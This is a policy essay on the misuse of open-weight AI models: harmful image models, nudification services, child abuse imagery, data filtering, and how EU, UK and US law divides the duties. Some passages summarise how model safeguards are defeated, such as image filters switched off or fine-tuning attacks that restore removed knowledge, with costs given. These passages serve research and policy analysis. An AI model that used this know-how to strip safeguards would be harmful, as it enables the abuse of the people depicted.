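Outsiders can't see how people use downloaded models, but they can count the models available for download. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, did this for image models on eight hosting sites. They listed everything that the rules of any site forbid or restrict (one site, CivArchive, publishes no rules). They then searched for 99 terms drawn from this list, such as "nudify", and found 42,906 candidate models. They used GPT-5 to classify each model from its description, tags and sample images. It identified 28,948 that generate images from text, of which 23,947 were advertised for at least one use on the list. Two experts checked a sample of 500 and found that about 88% of GPT-5's harmful labels were right.

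Wang and colleagues' total counts every version and every copy separately. The hosting sites mark 9,760 of the entries as copies, which leaves about 14,200. "Harmful" here means contrary to some site's rules, so the total includes a great deal of legal pornography and many copyrighted cartoon characters.

| Advertised use (a model can have several) | Entries | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised poses, angles or props | 17,499 | 73% |
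| Copyrighted characters and similar | 9,065 | 38% |
| Minors in sexual contexts | 1,105 | 4.6% |
| Likenesses of real people | 935 | 3.9% |

The two smallest categories in the table are the most serious. Their counts may also be the least complete, because people who make models for abusing children have good reason to avoid obvious search terms. The developer of one model said its training pictures came from a particular person's OnlyFans, X, Instagram and Reddit accounts. Wang and colleagues found 15 more models that similarly targeted named content creators.

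About 95% of the entries are LoRAs, small add-on files that steer an existing model towards a character, a person or a sexual act. The other 1,141 are complete models. Only 45 of these included the Safety Checker, a free filter for harmful images, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off. Because developers can leave the filter out, it evidently does not stop those who want harmful images.

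The researchers also tested 170 of the models, along with the 18 general-purpose models they were built on. An AI judge rated the harmfulness of the images from 1 to 5. The general-purpose models averaged 3.07, and the tailored ones averaged 3.42 on the subjects they were made for. The difference is modest, so deleting every tailored model would leave much of the ability to make harmful images in place. The average probably understates what a tailored model adds when it reproduces a private person's face, because a general-purpose model would not normally be able to do so.

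### Nudification services and images of children

Nudification services put a model behind a simple website or app, so a customer needs only a photo. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) summarises two earlier studies, one of 20 popular nudification websites and one of 29 undressing apps. Many of the websites targeted women and offered to place them in sexual positions as well as undress them. The apps' design and marketing encouraged such images. Because the sellers advertise the abuse, these services are hard to describe as neutral products that customers misuse.

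On 4chan's *Adult Requests* board, users ask for sexual images of particular people and other users make them for free. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that 55.78% of the targets were not celebrities, rising to 60.26% for videos. One board can't represent all such activity, but on this one, even a perfect filter for famous names would have missed more than half of the victims.

Altered open-weight image models have become the most common way of making child abuse imagery, according to Casper and colleagues, who cite the Internet Watch Foundation (a British charity that works to get such images removed) and others. This finding doesn't show how many images exist, and nobody can count those that offenders make and keep at home. Some offenders also fine-tune models into dedicated abuse generators and openly offer them for sale to other offenders on secondary marketplaces, according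 to Potapov in *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, a post for the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against child sexual exploitation.

Ordinary-looking software can combine the same components. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used models from their list, though only 15 were designed for harmful services. One of the 15 combined a language model without safeguards and a pornographic image model for sexual role-play, and its characters included one described as a 17-year-old girl. The researchers don't report that it produced abuse images, but neither model had anything to prevent it.

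### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

A developer that wants to publish a model can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it, so that there is none to unlock. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about subjects related to biological weapons. They measured this with a public set of fairly harmless questions on topics such as virology, as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

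The filter began with a list of keywords. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to be flagged and went straight into the training data. The strict version removed all the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents during the last phase of training, which reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

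The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. After 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the model), the filtered models still did poorly on the questions. Safeguards that developers add after training failed more than ten times sooner. One of these safeguards even failed after further training on harmless Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models.

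The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost $136 if each rented for $4 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the need for computing power won't stop anyone and think the main obstacle is finding good training material. The public questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, and they guess that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts.

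But only one attacker has to pay to restore the missing knowledge. If somebody spends $50,000 on this and 10,000 people download the resulting model, the cost is $5 each. Filtering therefore protects much better against people working alone than against people who share their models.

The filtered models also answered well when the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt. A second defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, prevented this. No combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. This weakness matters less for information that anyone can look up, since a person who can find the right paper can read it without a model.

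*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) refined the method by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. It found that this suppresses unwanted abilities equally well and does less damage to useful ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filtering has a stronger effect on larger models, but that evidence only covers models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. According to Casper and colleagues, however, one form of filtering did not work when researchers applied it to gpt-oss, a leading model.

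Filtering training data also helps prevent only some crimes. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as being abusive. Building a weapon requires such facts, but phishing emails and romance scams require only fluent writing, which developers cannot filter out.

### Hardening a model or holding it back

Developers have also tried to train models to resist later fine-tuning. Researchers who propose these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same methods, the best withstand several hundred. Some of the more resistant methods also make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

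Since hardening is unreliable, developers need to know before release what an altered version of their model could do. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI tested this by fine-tuning gpt-oss for harmful purposes, and reported that the resulting models stayed below its threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published such a test. This is a serious omission because a developer that discovers a problem after release can't do much about it.

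A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.AI, a Chinese company, first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then offered it through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.AI, present this as a good example. Staged release gives defenders a head start and lets the developer withhold the weights if testing goes badly. Once the weights are published, the developer has no more control over the model than if it had published them on the first day.

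The decision to publish a model depends partly on what is already available. Many researchers judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and tools. This is reasonable for a single model, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions accumulate. If ten successive releases each raised a risk by 5%, each increase might look acceptable, yet the risk would rise by 63% in total.

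### What happened when a hosting site acted

Civitai, the largest host in Wang and colleagues' study, tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, someone copied many of its models to CivArchive, a site that lists models from elsewhere. When the study ended, 997 models that Civitai had removed were still available through CivArchive. The number of new harmful models on Civitai hardly fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

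Civitai still had 10,678 of the models, more than ten times as many as had survived removal by moving to the archive. The figures are at least as much evidence that Civitai was removing little as that moderation by hosts is pointless. Bengio and colleagues think removal is a significant barrier to casual offenders, who may not know where else to look, even though determined ones will find a copy.

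CivArchive also depends on a few other companies, because it mostly provides links. A quarter of its harmful models had copies stored on Hugging Face, a much larger and better-known host. Wang and colleagues traced these to 3,820 files in 942 collections, uploaded by 424 accounts. Four fifths of the collections had no description, which makes them hard for Hugging Face to notice because it relies heavily on user reports. Hugging Face could find them by following CivArchive's links, as the researchers did.

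Wang and colleagues propose that hosts share digital fingerprints of the model files they remove, much as platforms do with known abuse images. This would catch exact copies, even renamed ones. A little further training changes a model's fingerprint, so hosts would also need tools that recognise models derived from the original. Researchers are developing these tools, but people can defeat current versions with some effort.

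Four of the model makers apparently take moderation seriously. They put long strings of politically sensitive Chinese phrases in their models' descriptions, hoping that if a rival copied a model to a strictly moderated site, the site would delete it.

The most promising proposal from Wang and colleagues is for hosts and API providers to run safety filters on their own servers, where the model's maker can't switch them off. Runware, which runs image models for paying customers, offered 3,928 entries from the researchers' list through its API. Such a company receives the prompts and produces the images, so it can do everything a closed developer can, including blocking requests and banning customers. The filters wouldn't affect people who generate images at home, but they would reach customers who lack the hardware or patience to do so.

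### Payments, app stores and shared warnings

Many of the model makers also want to earn money, which gives other companies some influence over them. Wang and colleagues found that 43% of the outside links in model descriptions led to sites such as Patreon and Ko-fi, where people sell images, better versions of models or custom training. One group of 668 models, mostly pornography and copyrighted characters, was connected to a business that took orders through a Google form and listed 914 completed commissions in a Google document. Google could close both, and a payment company could refuse the money. The study didn't test how quickly such a business would recover. Advertising networks have similar influence over nudification services, which need a steady supply of new customers. But neither advertising networks nor payment companies can put financial pressure on volunteers who make images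 for free on 4chan.

App stores can remove a product from most people's phones in one step. Potapov writes that they have done so without warning after incidents involving synthetic media. She is recruiting members for the Tech Coalition and gives no names or numbers, so her account is weak evidence of how often this happens. The stores did not act over Grok, which suggests they may be slower to act against a large company. A nudification service that loses its app can still run a website.

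Platforms can warn each other about offenders. The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme has carried more than two million signals about suspected child exploitation and supported over 350,000 enforcement actions, according to Potapov. The totals include cases that don't involve AI, and they don't show how many offenders came back. A shared warning concerns the person who posted an image, so it is one of the few measures that work the same way whether the image came from a closed model or an open one.

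### The case for openness

Open-weight models have large benefits that a count of harmful models doesn't measure. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Speakers of a language that big developers neglect can adapt one themselves. Security teams can inspect a model and use it on their own networks. Child safety organisations turn to open models when closed ones refuse to discuss abuse at all. Much of the research on safeguards also depends on open models. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study how removing part of the training data changes the way a model works and behaves.

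François, Péran and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that openness can make AI safer. Their paper came out of a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University organised in 2024. A business that uses a closed model through an API usually gets some safety filters with it, while one that builds on an open model has to find its own. The available filters duplicate each other and often don't work together. Better shared tools would help the many small deployers who want to prevent misuse and can't afford to build a classifier, but they wouldn't stop offenders, who would not install them.

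François and colleagues also compare open models to open security software, quoting officials at the American cybersecurity agency CISA who report a general consensus that publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers. The comparison is fair for hacking, where attackers and defenders need the same abilities, but much weaker for nudification, because no defender needs a tool that makes fake nude images of strangers.

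How much a closed model's safeguards can achieve depends partly on how soon an open model matches its capabilities. Bengio and colleagues used data from 2025 to estimate the gap at less than a year, and Hossain and colleagues estimated it at several months. That may be enough time to repair software or prepare other defences against biological weapons or advanced hacking. The gap hardly matters for sexual images, because older models are already good enough to make them. About a fifth of the harmful image models whose origins Wang and colleagues could identify were built on early versions of Stable Diffusion, which have been free to download since 2022.

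## How laws divide the duty

So far, lawmakers have mostly given developers duties about rare disasters and platforms duties about illegal posts. The EU's new ban on nudification tools is the main exception. It requires developers to design their products to prevent a common form of abuse. Developers can't take back the older image models that people already use to make fake nude images of strangers, but lawmakers can still act against the businesses that sell this as a service and the sites that spread the results.

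### Developers and large-scale harm

The EU's AI Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including from chemical and biological weapons and from hacking, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026.

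Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta declined, according to the Digital Rights Foundation's *EU’s AI transparency rules for AI content and deepfakes take effect*. Meta has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are narrower. They require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

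| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

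A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for each violation in California.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Romance scams, nudified photos and nearly all shootings fall well below that threshold. The law also leaves each developer to write its own plan, so a cautious company lawyer might recommend promising less. Plans must be published, which discourages this to some extent because outsiders can compare them.

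For ordinary fraud, some legislators have placed duties on the companies that handle the money. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. This rule roughly fits the least-cost-avoider test, and it gives the firms a reason to stop suspicious transfers whether or not the fraudster used AI. In September 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked the public whether it should also act against the way platforms optimise advertisements, which may help scammers who impersonate businesses and government agencies.

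### Platforms and illegal posts

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires any company that hosts users' content to let people report illegal material and to deal with those reports promptly. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the wider risks they create. The Commission can fine these large services up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges and a lack of transparency, in a case unrelated to Grok.

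The DSA suits large social networks better than the sites where much sexual deepfake material appears. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures of celebrities and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They connected 50 members with such material, including about one in six of all female members. Manipulated sexual images of only eight members, all women, were live on the sites. The biographies or portraits of 22 members appeared on pages that linked to an AI tool for making such images. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from sites that no longer existed, in some cases because the authorities had seized them.

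The "one in six" figure therefore doesn't mean that one in six women in the Parliament had a live deepfake. But the study supports the researchers' complaint that the DSA's strongest duties don't cover the small, often offshore sites where most of the harm occurs. The researchers want search engines to remove all results for a site once the authorities have seized it. They also want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to have a duty to check whom they serve.

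Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and remove it once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudification site, £50,000 for failing to check users' ages and so letting children reach pornography. The age-check rules did not address the site's main business of undressing people in images. In 2026 Ofcom also fast-tracked a measure for platforms to match uploads against fingerprints of known intimate images, which should help women whose pictures keep reappearing.

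In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to offer a way to report such images and remove them, along with any copies, within 48 hours of a request (FTC, 2026). The FTC, the US consumer regulator, sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026) gives instructions for victims who want to complain to the agency about an unanswered request.

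According to Shultz and colleagues, Britain has also adopted a 48-hour limit, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. A fixed limit is easier for a victim to rely on and for a regulator to check. But the 48 hours start when the victim makes her request. If someone posts a picture at noon on Monday and the woman in it discovers and reports it at noon on Thursday, the platform has until noon on Saturday, five days after the post.

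### The EU ban on nudification tools

The ban is part of a law meant mainly to simplify the AI Act. It was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025, but the Council (which represents national governments) and the Parliament added it in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law also delayed many duties for "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, as EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) points out.

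The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains a ban covering realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it sells a system intended to make such material, or if it sells a general system for which producing it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and fails to provide adequate safeguards.

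The regulation's introduction lists safeguards that might count, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, classifiers, limits on use, abuse detection and a way to report problems. Several of these are work for trust and safety teams, so a developer can't meet the duty just by installing a filter. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse, but they don't have to be perfect.

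A system meant for making intimate images remains legal if it can reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. This is difficult because the customer is usually not the person in the photo, and the most popular sites don't come close to doing it. Shultz and the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to ten of these sites. Eight removed some of her clothing and six undressed her completely without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). The sites' only check was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent.

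Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten sites tested were still accessible from at least two EU countries on 2 December, the day the ban began to apply. A first-day test can't show whether enforcement will work, but the sites had had more than four months' notice since the law was published in July.

Who enforces the ban depends on who built the system. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company or corporate group also built its underlying general-purpose model, and the Commission supervises AI built into a very large platform. Either rule would bring a product like Grok on X under EU-level supervision. A small nudification site running an open-weight model would normally fall to a national authority. Austria had not named one by the day the ban began, according to Grüne (2026), the country's Green party. The party campaigned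 for the ban and was criticising the government, but if its claim is right, the gap is serious because small sites advertise the abuse most openly.

The fines for such sites are also smaller than the headline maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that large companies face whichever is higher and small and medium-sized ones whichever is lower. A nudification business with €2 million in turnover could therefore pay at most €140,000. An order to leave the market would be a bigger threat to such a business than the fine, provided that it can be enforced against an offshore company.

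The European Commission has started with companies that are easier to reach. It announced in *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had asked Google, Apple and Meta how they prevent nudification apps from spreading through their app stores, search results and social networks. It made these requests under the DSA, using the law for platforms to support a ban on a product. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

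The EU ban doesn't help remove pictures that already exist. In *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*, Yokota (2026) therefore reads it alongside the Digital Services Act, which provides the reporting procedures and remedies that a victim needs afterwards.

Minnesota has passed its own law against nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, detests the apps but thinks the company has a good case because the law is far too broad. The EU's lawmakers tried to avoid this objection by excluding cartoons, medical images and pictures that reveal no intimate parts. But European courts balance free speech against other rights more readily than American courts do, so an American law that copied the EU's text might still be struck down.

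### When somebody removes a safeguard

Under the AI Act, a "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A deployer breaks the nudification ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, including by getting round a safeguard. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image generator for shoe advertisements does not break the ban, even if the provider should have protected the system better.

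A business that removes a safeguard and sells the result becomes a provider of its own system and is responsible for it. The original developer may also be responsible, depending on how hard the safeguard was to remove, because the ban covers foreseeable outcomes that don't require "significant technical modification". A developer would probably still be responsible if its customers could switch off the nudity filter in a settings menu, but probably not if someone had retrained its open-weight model on thousands of pornographic images.

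The hard cases are in between. For example, an open image model may come with a separate filter, such as the Safety Checker, that a user can easily turn off. If regulators decide that turning it off isn't a significant modification, developers of open models will have to build protection into the model itself, which is currently much less reliable. If they decide it is one, a developer could comply by adding a filter it knows people will remove. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so the answer may become clearer soon.

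When people report a way round the safeguards, the law requires the provider to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system. The publisher of an open model can't recall it, so a reasonable measure might be to offer a corrected version.

The AI Act has clearer rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. A company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then share technical information with that company, unless the provider had clearly ruled out such a change. American federal law has no comparable scheme for AI, so the division of duties in the United States depends largely on the companies' contract and on state law about negligence and defective products.

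### Whether a chatbot is a platform

Platform laws are written for companies that store or distribute what users post. A chatbot company's own system generates the answer and shows it to one user. Ofcom says the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with each other on the service, if it searches several websites, or if it can produce pornography. Chatbots that can produce pornography must also have age checks. A chatbot that only talks to one person at a time can fall outside the Act. The British government announced in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

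The EU's approach depends on what the service does. Regulation 2026/1744 expressly recognises that an AI system can be a very large platform or search engine, or part of one, as Grok's account is on X. In such cases, the company's yearly DSA risk assessment is the starting point, and the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. A private conversation in a standalone app fits the DSA less easily.

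In the United States, the question is usually whether Section 230 applies. This 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post therefore generally can't sue Facebook for it. But the law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information as a provider of it, so a company that is partly responsible loses the protection.

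On a plain reading of Section 230, an AI company is at least partly responsible for what its model writes. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that a flat-sharing website could lose the law's protection for discriminatory profiles because it had required users to answer discriminatory questions. ChatGPT contributes far more to its answers than that site did to its users' profiles. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated text, but the Court did not decide the point.

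The opposing argument, that a model only processes what the user gives it, is most convincing when the model adds little. A scammer who pastes in his own message for translation supplies nearly all the information, but he supplies very little if he asks for a plan to deceive a widow and the model invents one. Courts may therefore reach different conclusions about different answers from the same chatbot. With a nudified photo, the user supplies the face and the instruction, but the model supplies the naked body, which is the harmful part.

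Losing Section 230 protection doesn't make a company liable. A plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong, and that it caused the harm. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, for example, OpenAI is arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone. Section 230 still protects a social network from most lawsuits over an AI-made image that a user posts, if another company's AI made the image. X would have more trouble arguing that someone else created an image that Grok made and posted.

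### Reporting threats of violence

American law has long required online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but this duty doesn't extend to a user who may be planning a shooting. SB 53's 24-hour rule applies to a defined set of serious incidents with frontier models, which would not normally include a user discussing an attack on a school. California's law on companion chatbots requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service, but such a referral is different from calling the police.

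The EU already has a broader rule. Under Article 18 of the DSA, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information suggesting that someone has committed, or is likely to commit, a crime that threatens a person's life or safety. Unlike the test OpenAI used in June 2025, the article doesn't require the danger to be imminent. OpenAI might therefore have had to report a case like Van Rootselaar's if she had been in the EU and ChatGPT counted as a hosting service. ChatGPT may count because it stores conversations at the user's request, but the DSA was designed for services that host posts and files.

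Canada is still deciding what to require. Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting, would give chatbot companies a duty to act "responsibly" (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). It also includes crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*). How much this would change depends on the details, since a company could have a protocol that directs a user to a helpline without involving the police.

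British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the online safety bill but said it fell short of what the province had asked for (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI to account (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would deal with AI safety that autumn, but it wasn't clear whether he meant the existing bill or a new one (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

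The penalties in a reporting law would greatly affect how many innocent people companies report. Suppose a report costs a company $50 in staff time, and failing to report a user who goes on to attack someone costs it a $1 million fine. The company saves money by reporting whenever:

chance of an attack × $1,000,000 > $50

A law that penalises companies for each attacker they miss could lead them to report any user with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of carrying out an attack. At that threshold, the police would receive reports on 19,999 harmless people for each attacker. A law could avoid some of these reports by penalising companies for lacking a proper review process instead.

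### One photo under three sets of rules

Suppose a man uses a small company's app to turn a colleague's holiday photo into a realistic nude, then posts it on a large social network owned by a different company. The colleague, an adult woman who hasn't consented, finds the picture and reports it.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| App company | Breaks the new ban unless it has adequate safeguards | Largely outside the Online Safety Act if the app has no sharing, search or pornography; privacy law may apply | No federal ban on the tool; state laws vary |
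| The man, for making it | Depends on national criminal law | Commits an offence | Commits no crime under the Take It Down Act |
| The man, for posting it | Depends on national criminal law | Commits an offence | Commits a federal crime, with up to two years in prison |
| Social network | Must act promptly once she reports it | Must remove it within 48 hours | Must remove it within 48 hours |

An app that makes nude images usually counts as a pornography service in Britain, so its owner must check users' ages, as in Itai Tech's case. Age checks wouldn't have protected the woman in this example, because the man is an adult. In December 2025 the British government announced a separate criminal offence for creating or supplying nudification tools, which targets the app company more directly.

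The EU's ban on using such systems applies to deployers, and the man is probably not a deployer because he used the app for personal purposes. The company that sold him the app breaks EU law, but his own punishment depends on the country. An EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise some sharing of sexual deepfakes by June 2027, which should reduce the differences between countries.

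If someone uses an app to make a sexual deepfake of a person without their consent but never posts it, the social network has nothing to remove and the Take It Down Act doesn't apply. Making the image is still a crime under British law, but the police would have to find out about it. The EU ban could have stopped the person from making it, but only if an authority had already forced the app to add safeguards or leave the market.

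If the app had put her in a bikini instead, the EU ban and the Take It Down Act would generally not apply, because the picture would show no intimate parts or sexual activity. British law is somewhat wider and can cover a person shown in underwear. Many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok were of women in bikinis, so the EU ban that followed would not have prevented them.
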